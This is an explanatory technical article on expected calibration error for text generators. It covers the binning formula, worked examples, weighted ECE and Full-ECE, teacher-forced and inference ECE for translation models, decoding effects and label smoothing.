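# Expected calibration error for text generators: how it is computed on generated output and where it misleads

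## Calibration, and how expected calibration error is computed

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system's confidence in its predictions differs from how often those predictions are right. Researchers devised it for classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. They now also apply it to text generators such as translation systems and chatbots, which produce output piece by piece and assign each piece a probability.

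Confidence here means the number between 0 and 1 that a system attaches to a prediction, usually a probability taken straight from the model. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. A system is calibrated if the two agree at every level of confidence: out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.7, 70 are right. If only 50 are right, the system is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are right it is underconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

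$$P(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The condition applies to large numbers of predictions. A single dry day after a forecast of an 80% chance of rain does not show that the forecast was wrong. Meteorologists were checking forecasts in bulk a century ago, and *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten probability bands. In the band from 40 to 49%, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

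Calibration is also different from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that reports 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are wrong.

### The formula and a worked example

Nobody can check the condition directly on a finite test set. Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and the accuracy of a single prediction is either 0 or 1. The usual way out is to group predictions of similar confidence. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into *M* bins of equal width and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence. For each bin *B<sub>m</sub>*, work out the accuracy, acc(*B<sub>m</sub>*), and the average confidence, conf(*B<sub>m</sub>*). Then

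$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of predictions in the bin and *n* the number in the whole test set. In words, ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin counting in proportion to its size. Multiplying by 100 gives percentage points.

Suppose a system makes ten predictions, five at confidence 0.9 and five at 0.6, and gets three right in each group.

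| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of all predictions | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 points |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0 points |

The ECE is 15 points, and all of it comes from the predictions at 0.9.

The absolute value in the formula stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling across bins. If all five predictions at 0.6 in the example were right, the system would be overconfident by 30 points in one bin and underconfident by 40 in the other, which gives an ECE of 35 points. Its average confidence over all ten predictions would be 0.75 and its overall accuracy 0.8, so comparing the two averages would show a gap of only 5 points. The absolute value also removes the sign of the error, so an ECE of 35 points could come from a system that is overconfident, underconfident, or a mixture of both,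 as here.

Any such figure is a biased estimate of the true calibration error, which is the gap we would measure with unlimited data and no binning. For this reason, Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to read the first E in ECE as "estimated".

A reliability diagram shows the calibration error in each bin, which ECE averages into a single number. It plots one point per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. In the original example, the predictions at 0.6 give a point at (0.6, 0.6), on the diagonal, while those at 0.9 give a point at (0.9, 0.6), which is 0.3 below it. ECE is the average of these vertical distances from the diagonal, weighted by bin size.

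The basic diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, as Guo and colleagues warn. A point far off the line may stand for five predictions or five thousand, so many researchers add a histogram underneath or scale the markers by bin size. Silva Filho and colleagues also show that placing a marker at the middle of the bin, instead of at the average confidence of the predictions inside it, can make a perfectly calibrated system look wrong by up to half the bin's width, or 5 percentage points with ten equal-width bins.

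### Where the measure came from

Papers that use ECE usually credit it to Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht's *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), though the formula had already appeared in their 2014 preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They worked with yes/no classifiers and ten bins, and in each bin they compared the average predicted probability of "yes" with the share of cases where "yes" was true. They also proposed maximum calibration error, which takes the largest gap in any bin instead of the average gap. In the worked example it would be 30 points.

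Guo and colleagues applied ECE to networks that choose among many classes, and changed what it measures. They kept only the probability of the class the network picked, and compared it with how often the pick was right. The formula looks the same, so the change is easy to miss. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 30 predictions over three classes, using five bins. ECE is 18.7 points when the first class is treated as "yes" and the other two as "no", and 21.2 points when the top choice is scored. Work on text generators mostly uses the top-choice version.

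The 2017 paper became known for its finding as well as its method. On a standard set of images, an old five-layer network had confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. That finding is now dated. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration methods, cites a 2021 comparison in which newer image architectures were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Overconfidence should therefore be measured for each system, not assumed because the system is a large neural network.

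### How a text generator arrives at its probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It starts from an input *x*, such as a question or a sentence to translate, and from the tokens already in place, known as the prefix. From these it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of France is", in an illustration from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the token "Paris" has probability 0.92. The system picks a token, adds it to the prefix and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole output *y* of *T* tokens is the product of the probabilities along the way:

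$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* and *y<sub><t</sub>* denotes all the tokens before it. The factorisation is exact because it is the chain rule of probability.

The model supplies only the probabilities, and a separate procedure, decoding, turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which can produce a less probable sequence overall. Say a translation model gives "The" probability 0.6 and "A" probability 0.4 as the first word, and the best next word has probability 0.5 after "The" but 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding starts with "The", and its two-word opening has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The best opening that starts with "A" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

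Beam search can find the better opening because it keeps several partial outputs, extends each one and retains the highest-scoring results. An output's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which gives the same ranking as the product of their probabilities. Each added token lowers the score, so long outputs are at a disadvantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the common correction, which divides the sum by the output's length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1.

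Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, while top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold such as 0.9. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

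Beam search suits tasks like translation, but according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned it. An ECE figure for generated text applies to a model together with a decoding method, because the same model may write different tokens, at different probabilities, under another method.

Reshaping the distribution also changes the probabilities themselves. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 2 discards the last token and raises the first token's probability to 0.625. A temperature of 0.5 instead raises it to about 0.66, and greedy decoding picks the first token every time. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, points out that probability bounds only make sense relative to the distribution in use, and the same holds for calibration. Anyone computing ECE therefore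 has to state which of these probabilities they used as the confidence.

To correct overconfidence, Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The temperature setting used in text generation does the same arithmetic. Guo and colleagues chose the constant to fit held-out data, whereas people who run chatbots choose it to make the text more or less varied. If the reshaped probabilities are used as the confidence, changing the temperature to control variety will also change the calibration error.

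### From one choice to many

A classifier chooses from a fixed list with one right answer, and a language model taking a multiple-choice exam does nearly the same. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The model scored each option, and the probability of the option it selected was taken as its confidence. Where that confidence averaged 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. The test was possible only because there were options to score, and the paper describes the calibration of long-form text as an open area of research.

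Free text has no such list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible outputs of ten tokens, and several of them, worded differently, may be right. Each token also becomes part of the prefix for the next, so an early wrong word changes the probabilities of everything after it and may change which continuations make sense.

Treating the whole output as a single classification, with p(*y*|*x*) as the confidence, works poorly for long outputs because the product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly. If each token has probability 0.9, a twenty-token output has probability 0.12 and a fifty-token output about 0.005, so nearly all long outputs would fall into the lowest bin whatever their quality. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) gives this as the reason for measuring calibration token by token. Volodymyr Kuleshov and Percy Liang had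 proposed a more general approach in 2015, which *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing* (2020) takes up. The approach is to decide first which "events of interest" matter for the use at hand, then check the probabilities of those events. An event could be that a particular token is right, or that an answer names the right person in whatever words.

The same ECE formula applies to generated text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that it needs only a confidence and a correctness label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) for each prediction, and that the difficulty lies in defining them. For generated text, this means deciding which number to use as the confidence, what makes a prediction correct, and whether one prediction is a token, a whole output or a meaning.

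For example, suppose a model is asked "Who wrote Hamlet?" and answers "William Shakespeare". The reference, the approved answer the output is compared with, is "Shakespeare". The model gives "William" a probability of 0.7, and then "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.99. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each name as one token and ignore the token that ends the answer.

- Token by token, position against position, there are two predictions and both are wrong: the reference has "Shakespeare" where the model wrote "William", and nothing in second place.
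- As a whole output under exact match there is one wrong prediction. Its confidence is 0.69 if one takes the product, or 0.83 if one corrects for length by taking the geometric mean.
- By meaning the answer is right. If the model also gave probability 0.28 to the plain answer "Shakespeare", its confidence in that meaning is about 0.97.

If every answer in a test set were like this one, the same model would have an ECE of about 85 points measured by tokens, 69 by whole outputs (using the product) and 3 by meaning.

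An evaluator can also take the confidence from what the model writes instead of from its probabilities, either by asking it to state in words how sure it is or by judging its hedging and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Chatbot users normally see only the statements.

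### What model developers report

Developers of the best-known models publish very little about calibration. For their September 2026 position paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. None of the nine documents reports calibration, though all give results on dozens of benchmarks. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

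Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name one earlier exception, OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which documented that training on human feedback affected the model's calibration. They conclude that instruction tuning and human-feedback training both damage calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, published the year before (2025), suggests a narrower conclusion, at least for one family of models. It compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The version whose training included preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in a pair, was badly calibrated. The base version and the one trained only on example answers were better calibrated.

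The position paper attributes the missing figures to convention, which seems right for much of what developers test. Benchmarks in mathematics, coding and short-answer questions already come with a correctness label, so reporting an ECE takes little extra work. It still takes some, because even a multiple-choice score depends on which tokens one takes to represent the answer, as the same paper acknowledges. For open-ended text, researchers have not yet agreed on what the confidence or the correctness label should be, so a developer would have to settle both before publishing a figure.

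## Calibration of next-token probabilities when the model is given the reference text

One way of testing a text generator settles both the confidence and the correctness label in advance. Instead of letting the model write, the evaluator takes a text that a person has already written and has the model predict it one token at a time. At every position the model receives the reference's earlier tokens as its prefix, whatever it would have written itself. This is teacher forcing, and developers train most language models the same way. The model's prediction is its most probable token, and it is right if it equals the reference's next token:

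$$\hat y_t=\arg\max_v\, p(v\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \text{confidence}_t=p(\hat y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \text{label}_t=1 \text{ if } \hat y_t=y_t, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Putting these confidences and labels into the ECE formula gives teacher-forced ECE, which some papers call "training ECE".

Suppose a model is translating "Die Katze schläft" and the reference is "The cat is asleep".

| Prefix the model receives | Its top token | Confidence | Next token in the reference | Label |
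|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | The | 0.80 | The | 1 |
| The | cat | 0.95 | cat | 1 |
| The cat | is | 0.60 | is | 1 |
| The cat is | sleeping | 0.70 | asleep | 0 |
| The cat is asleep | (end of sentence) | 0.90 | (end of sentence) | 1 |

In the fourth row, the model gives the highest probability to "sleeping". When generating freely, it would have continued from "The cat is sleeping". Under teacher forcing, "sleeping" counts as a wrong prediction and is discarded, and the model makes its fifth prediction from the reference text.

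This evaluation takes little compute or human effort. The evaluator knows every prefix beforehand, so many models can process a whole sentence in one pass. The evaluator doesn't need to choose a decoding method or have anyone judge the output. A set of 3,000 sentences with 25 tokens each gives 75,000 labeled predictions.

Teacher-forced ECE measures how well the model's probabilities forecast human text. The 0.70 in the table is the model's probability that this translator wrote "sleeping" next, not the probability that "sleeping" is a good translation. Synonyms do not necessarily worsen the score. If translators write "sleeping" in 70% of such places and "asleep" in the rest, a confidence of 0.70 in "sleeping" is exactly right, even though "sleeping" is counted as wrong in the other 30%, where it would also be a good translation.

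The training objective also gives a reason to expect a low score when the test text resembles the training text. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, the sum of −log *p* over the reference's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one. With unlimited data, that sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so the model should be close to calibrated.

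### Translation models in 2019

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, found calibration errors of 2.9 to 9.8 points in six publicly available translation models under teacher forcing. This surprised them because testing matches training in that setting. They had expected poor calibration on prefixes the models generated themselves because of exposure bias, meaning that a model trained only on human prefixes may predict poorly from its own. They measured the errors with a variant they call weighted ECE, explained below, which covers the model's other candidate tokens as well as the top one.

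Five of the six models were overconfident. The worst was an English–Vietnamese system, whose predictions in the highest-confidence bin had an average confidence of 0.98 but an accuracy of 0.82. The sixth model, an early Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), was slightly underconfident. Its developers had trained it to give the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, which discourages extreme confidence.

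Calibration was worst for the end-of-sentence token, which a model outputs to stop writing. In one English–German model, only about 60% of the end-of-sentence predictions with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 were right. The older recurrent models gave the token too much probability and the Transformer gave it too little. An error like this can have little effect on the overall ECE. If one prediction in 25 is the end-of-sentence token, a 30-point error on it adds only about 1 point. The error matters far more in use, since a model that gives the token too much probability will cut translations short.

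Kumar and Sarawagi suspected that the models made too little use of coverage, which is how much of the source sentence they had already translated. They also looked at attention, which is how a model weighs the source words at each step. In four of the five recurrent models, calibration was worse where attention was spread over many source words. In the fifth, this was true only for predictions with confidence above 0.8.

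They then built a correction that adjusts each token's probability using coverage, the spread of attention and the probability itself, and compared it with ordinary temperature scaling.

| Model | Weighted ECE (points) | After temperature scaling | After their correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, English–Vietnamese | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Recurrent, English–German, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
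| Recurrent, English–German, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Recurrent, German–English, standard design | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Recurrent, German–English, Google's design | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Transformer, English–German | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

A single temperature calibrated the recurrent models nearly as well as the elaborate method did, but it made the Transformer's calibration worse. A low token-level error also did not guarantee calibrated translations, since the Transformer was far worse calibrated than the other models when Kumar and Sarawagi compared expected and actual quality for whole sentences.

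The finding did not hold for every translation model of the time. An English–French system from Facebook's FairSeq toolkit was well calibrated, both in an earlier study by Myle Ott and colleagues and in Kumar and Sarawagi's first measurements. Kumar and Sarawagi did not establish the reason for the difference.

### How small errors mislead beam search

Temperature scaling leaves a classifier's top choice unchanged, so miscalibration affects only how far one can trust its confidence. In a text generator, miscalibration can also change the output. Kumar and Sarawagi illustrate this with a two-token translation whose correct version is "That's awesome". The model gives "That's" probability 0.6 as the first token and "It's" 0.4, but the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. It correctly gives "awesome" probability 0.6 after "That's" and "ok" 0.91 after "It's". The model therefore makes "It's ok"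 slightly more probable than "That's awesome" (0.364 against 0.36), whereas the true probabilities are 0.273 and 0.42.

| Output | With the model's probabilities | With the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| That's awesome | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.360 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.420 |
| It's ok | 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 | 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273 |

A beam search that keeps two candidates finds both outputs and returns "It's ok", which scores 0.004 higher. Greedy decoding picks "That's" at the first step and gets the right answer. Beam search does worse because its wider search reaches a candidate whose score is too high. The model ranked the two first tokens correctly, so its top-token accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

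This could explain why translation quality often fell at the time as developers widened the beam. Kumar and Sarawagi tested the explanation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations. When they widened the beam from 10 to 80, one English–German model lost 0.4 BLEU points before their correction and 0.1 after it. When they widened it from 4 to 12, the Transformer lost 1.2 points before correction and 0.4 after. Five of the six models lost less after correction, while the sixth lost slightly more (0.6 instead of 0.5). The effects are small, and some of the data used to fit the correction came from the development set used for this test. The results support miscalibration as one cause of the drop in quality, though some of the drop remained after correction.

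### Weighted ECE

In the "It's ok" example the damage came from the runner-up. Ordinary ECE would record that the top token, "That's", was underconfident, and would leave out the excess probability on "It's". Beam search relies on both numbers, and so does sampling. Kumar and Sarawagi therefore defined a version that covers every token in the vocabulary and weights each by its own probability. Write *p<sub>t</sub>*(*v*) for the probability of token *v* at position *t*, and *n* for the number of positions. Then

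$$\text{weighted ECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{p_t(v)\,\in\,\text{bin }m} p_t(v)\,\bigl(\mathbf 1[y_t=v]-p_t(v)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

where **1**[*y<sub>t</sub>* = *v*] is 1 if *v* is the reference's token and 0 otherwise. The result is the ECE of a system that draws its prediction at random according to its own probabilities, instead of always taking the top token. A token with probability 0.4 then counts four times as much as one with 0.1.

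Kumar and Sarawagi's example of the advantage of weighted ECE over ordinary ECE contains an arithmetic error. The example compares two distributions over three labels, (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), where the first label is correct. Ordinary ECE is 0.50 for both, since the top choice has probability 0.5 and is wrong. Kumar and Sarawagi give the weighted ECE as 0.42 for the first distribution and 0.50 for the second, and conclude that the first scores better. But the terms they print for the first are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which add up to 0.50. Weighted ECE is therefore also the same for both distributions.

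Weighted ECE can detect miscalibration that ordinary ECE misses. Suppose that at every position a model gives token A probability 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.1, but the reference contains A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. Ordinary ECE is 0 because the top token, A, is perfectly calibrated. Weighted ECE is 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 30 = 15 points. A beam search with two candidates would keep B at every step when it should keep C.

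### Class-wise ECE and Full-ECE

Class-wise ECE is an older way of covering the whole distribution. It compares the probabilities the model gave each class with how often that class was the right answer, then averages the results over all classes. Researchers still use it where there are few classes. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) defines it alongside ordinary ECE, but drops both for free-form answers because there is no fixed list of possible answers. Next tokens come from a fixed list, so class-wise ECE can be calculated for them, but most tokens are too rare for it to be reliable, and the average gives each rare token as much weight as a common one such as "the". In *Full-ECE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens in a test set of 5,000 sentences and found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared ten times or fewer.

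Their alternative, Full-ECE, pools the probabilities of all tokens before sorting them into bins. In the notation above, their formula amounts to

$$\text{Full-ECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{p_t(v)\,\in\,\text{bin }m}\bigl(\mathbf 1[y_t=v]-p_t(v)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

Treating every probability in the vocabulary as a separate prediction gives weighted ECE without the factor *p<sub>t</sub>*(*v*). Kumar and Sarawagi considered this and rejected it as incorrect and uninformative. They did not elaborate, but the arithmetic supports their conclusion. With a vocabulary of 50,000, nearly all the probabilities at any position are close to 0, and nearly all of those tokens do not appear there in the reference text, so the average calibration error will be tiny for almost any model.

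Full-ECE avoids that outcome through its denominator. Liu and colleagues divide by the number of positions, not by the number of probabilities, so the bin weights add up to the size of the vocabulary instead of to 1. The trivial predictions no longer dilute the result, but the result is no longer an average gap either. It can reach 200 points, because probability wrongly placed on one token is also missing from another, and Full-ECE counts both errors in full. The A, B and C example shows how far the choices matter:

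| Measure | Result in the example (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE, top token only | 0 |
| Weighted ECE | 15 |
| Full-ECE as published | 60 |
| Same sum divided by all 50,000 probabilities per position | 0.0012 |

The published formula for Full-ECE also does not match the definition it is meant to estimate. Liu and colleagues start by treating the model's output as a random draw from its distribution, which is the idea behind weighted ECE, though they do not cite Kumar and Sarawagi. Under that definition, each token should count in proportion to its probability of being drawn, but their formula for finite data counts every token equally. Restoring the missing weights turns Full-ECE into weighted ECE, so weighted ECE is the better choice for anyone who wants a figure on the usual scale.

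The evidence for Full-ECE is that it is stable. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of bins from 5 to 500 on two models, the relative standard deviation was about 8% for Full-ECE and more than 40% for class-wise ECE. They did not run the same comparison against weighted ECE. Full-ECE also fell steadily during the training of Baichuan-2, a 7-billion-parameter model.

Pooling can also hide errors on individual tokens. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.05 each at every position, but one appears 10% of the time and the other never appears. With ten bins, both tokens fall into the lowest bin, their errors cancel, and Full-ECE and weighted ECE are both 0. A systematic error on the end-of-sentence marker, for example, can be hidden in the same way. For a frequent token like that, a separate calibration check is feasible and more informative.

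Full-ECE seems to have had little influence so far, as no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used or criticised it. Weighted ECE is at least included in a review of the field, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025). Recent papers that measure next-token calibration mostly report ordinary top-token ECE.

### Large language models since then

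By that measure, language models that have only been through pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, now do very well. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found a teacher-forced ECE of 0.4 to 0.6 points across seven model sizes. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) report 0.3 to 1.2 points for models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters. Differences within that range mean little, since apparently the same baseline model has an ECE of 1.2 points in one of their tables and 0.4 in another. The 2019 figures are weighted, so they are not directly comparable, but the change is too large to dismiss. One likely reason is that a language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only once, while translation models went over the same sentence pairs many times and had more opportunity to overfit.

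Good calibration still depends on the training target. Both papers study distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher" (unrelated to teacher forcing). Storing the teacher's full distribution takes a lot of space, so developers often keep only its top few tokens. Anshumann and colleagues show that the student learns inflated probabilities as a result, because the probability of the discarded tokens is divided among the kept ones. The student's ECE was 2.2 points with 50 tokens kept and 10.6 with three. Drawing about 12 tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, instead of taking the top ones, lowered the ECE to 0.8.

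*Distillation Scaling Laws* tested the extreme case of student models trained only on the teacher's top token. They were overconfident on real text, and longer training made their calibration worse. But when calibration was measured against the teacher's top tokens instead of the reference tokens, the same students were well calibrated, and students trained on the teacher's full distribution were underconfident.

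Teacher-forced ECE depends on the kind of reference text as well as on the model. Suppose the next word in real text is A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the teacher's probabilities are accurate. A student that copies those probabilities gives A 0.6, while a student trained only on the teacher's top choices gives A nearly 1. Measured against real text, the first student is calibrated and the second is overconfident by about 40 percentage points. If the reference text instead consists of the teacher's top choices, the next word is always A, so the second student is calibrated and the first is underconfident by 40 points.

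Because of the same dependence, these low figures are limited evidence about chatbots. Anshumann and colleagues attribute their teacher models' good calibration to the absence of instruction tuning. Instruction tuning rewards a model for giving the answers its developers want, so predicting what a human writer would put next is no longer its only task.

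## Inference ECE: scoring the words the model itself has produced

A translation system in use has no reference text, so it predicts each word from its own earlier words. Teacher-forced ECE does not cover this situation. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, therefore measured calibration on the words of the finished translation. Their measure, inference ECE, is the ECE of the tokens the model generates this way.

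The confidences are easy to get because the model computes a probability for every token as it writes, but the correctness labels are harder. Under teacher forcing, the fifth prediction is correct if it matches the fifth word of the reference. In a translation the model wrote itself, the fifth word may correspond to the reference's third word, its seventh, or none of them.

Wang and colleagues aligned the output with the reference automatically, using translation edit rate (TER), a measure of translation quality from 2006. TER is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. An edit can replace, add or remove a word, or move a run of words. To count the edits, the TER program matches output words to reference words, and this alignment also gives a label for each output word.

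The full procedure has six steps.

1. Translate every sentence in the test set with the chosen decoding method.
2. Store the probability the model gave each token of the finished output.
3. Run the TER program on each output and its reference. It moves runs of words where that saves edits, then finds the cheapest way to turn one text into the other.
4. Label each output token as correct if it lines up with an identical token, as a substitution if it lines up with a different one, and as an insertion if it lines up with nothing. Correct tokens count as 1, the others as 0.
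5. Put any moved tokens back in their original places, so that each label is next to the right probability.
6. Pool the tokens of all sentences, sort them into bins by confidence and apply the ECE formula.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal yesterday" and the model writes "yesterday the committee turned down the plan".

| Output word | Confidence | TER label | Counts as |
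|---|---|---|---|
| yesterday | 0.5 | correct, after a move to the end | 1 |
| the | 0.9 | correct | 1 |
| committee | 0.9 | correct | 1 |
| turned | 0.5 | substitution for "rejected" | 0 |
| down | 0.9 | insertion | 0 |
| the | 0.9 | correct | 1 |
| plan | 0.5 | substitution for "proposal" | 0 |

TER accepts four of the seven words. Of the four words at confidence 0.9, three are right, an accuracy of 0.75. Of the three at 0.5, one is right, an accuracy of 0.33. So

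$$\mathrm{ECE}=\tfrac{4}{7}\,|0.75-0.9|+\tfrac{3}{7}\,|0.33-0.5|\approx 0.157$$

or 15.7 points. Accuracy is below confidence in both groups, so by this measure the model is overconfident.

The program could also have paired "down" with "rejected" and treated "turned" as the extra word. Both words count as wrong either way, so the ECE stays the same. The move matters more, because without it "yesterday" would be an insertion at the start of the sentence, and the ECE would be 30 points if the other labels stayed the same. A bilingual reader might accept all seven words, in which case the same confidences would be too low instead of too high.

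Words missing from the output do not enter the calculation, because there is no confidence to score for a word the model never wrote. An output consisting only of "the committee" would have two correct words out of two, although four words of the reference are missing. Wang and colleagues do map each missing word to a place in the output, but only in a separate analysis of error types. The end-of-sentence token gets no label either, since it is not part of the text that TER compares, although Kumar and Sarawagi had found it to be the worst calibrated token.

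### What the paper and its code leave open

Two people can follow this recipe on the same model and get different figures if they choose different settings. Wang and colleagues used the standard TER program without its text normalisation and let a run of words move by at most 50 positions, a limit that matters only in very long sentences. Neither the text of their paper nor the instructions for their code gives the number of bins.

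They also do not say whether TER aligned word fragments or whole words. Their models split rare words into several tokens, and they report results for fragments separately, so the fragments must have had labels. Suppose the output has "reject" + "s" where the reference has "reject" + "ed". Aligning fragments marks the first token right and the second wrong, while aligning whole words marks both wrong. A word split into three tokens also counts three times in the average, so rare words get extra weight.

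The largest gap is in the definition of confidence. Wang and colleagues define it as the probability of the model's top token at each step. That works for greedy decoding, which always outputs the top token, but they used beam search, which can output other tokens. In the earlier example of "That's awesome" and "It's ok", beam search returned "It's ok" even though "It's" had a probability of only 0.4 and "That's" had 0.6. The label applies to the word in the output, so the matching confidence is 0.4. The code that Wang and colleagues released does not resolve the ambiguity, because it takes a file with one probability per output token without specifying which probability to save.

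Temperature and truncated sampling add to the probabilities the evaluator could store. Suppose again that three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the first is right half of the time. The calibration error on that token is 0 if the evaluator stores the model's original probability, 12.5 points with the probability after top-*k* sampling with *k* = 2, and about 16 points with the probability at a temperature of 0.5. All three measurements are legitimate, but the first concerns the model alone, while the other two concern the model together with its decoding settings.

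Decoding also determines which of the teacher-forced measures is the natural counterpart. Ordinary ECE corresponds to greedy output, and weighted ECE to plain sampling.

### The 2020 results

Wang and colleagues tested the base-size Transformer on three language pairs. They trained on 1.9 million sentence pairs for English–Japanese, 4.5 million for English–German and 20.6 million for Chinese–English. On the English–German validation set, teacher-forced ECE was 1.39 points and inference ECE was 15.83. Reliability diagrams for the other two pairs show the same pattern.

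Most of the error was overconfidence, but low-confidence tokens were right more often than their confidence implied. This underconfidence was worse for English–Japanese than for Chinese–English. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller amount of Japanese training data.

They then examined which words were miscalibrated. To get a larger test set, they held out 100,000 training sentences and retrained the models without them. They counted a token as miscalibrated if the gap in its bin exceeded the inference ECE for that language pair. Averaged over the three pairs, the paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.57 between correct words and good calibration, and 0.42 between translation errors and good calibration. These figures are probably shares, meaning that 57% of correct words and 42% of errors were in well-calibrated bins, because the values for good and bad calibration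 add up to 1 in every row (once to 0.99). The difference is real but too small to pick out errors reliably.

Rare words, word fragments and content words such as nouns and verbs were miscalibrated more often than others. In Chinese–English, for instance, the 3,000 most frequent tokens made up 87.6% of all tokens but only 77.3% of the overconfident ones. These findings are weaker than they look, because a token counts as underconfident if its confidence falls in a range where the model is underconfident on average. The analysis therefore mainly shows which confidences rare words tend to receive, not whether the model is underconfident on those words. A separate ECE for each kind of word would have measured this directly.

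### Were teacher-forced models well calibrated or not?

Wang and colleagues describe translation models as well calibrated under teacher forcing and cite two studies in support. They misread one of them, by Kumar and Sarawagi, which found most of its models surprisingly miscalibrated in that setting. The other study does support them. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) measured a teacher-forced ECE of 5.6 points for an English–German Transformer trained without label smoothing and 1.9 points for one trained with it.

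Label smoothing changes the target in training. Normally the correct token has a target probability of 1 and every other token 0. With a smoothing rate *α* and a vocabulary of *K* tokens, the target for token *k* becomes

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,y_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where *y<sub>k</sub>* is the original 1 or 0. With the usual rate of 0.1, the correct token gets about 0.9 and the remaining tenth is spread evenly over the vocabulary. Smoothing thus removes the reward for pushing confidence all the way to 1.

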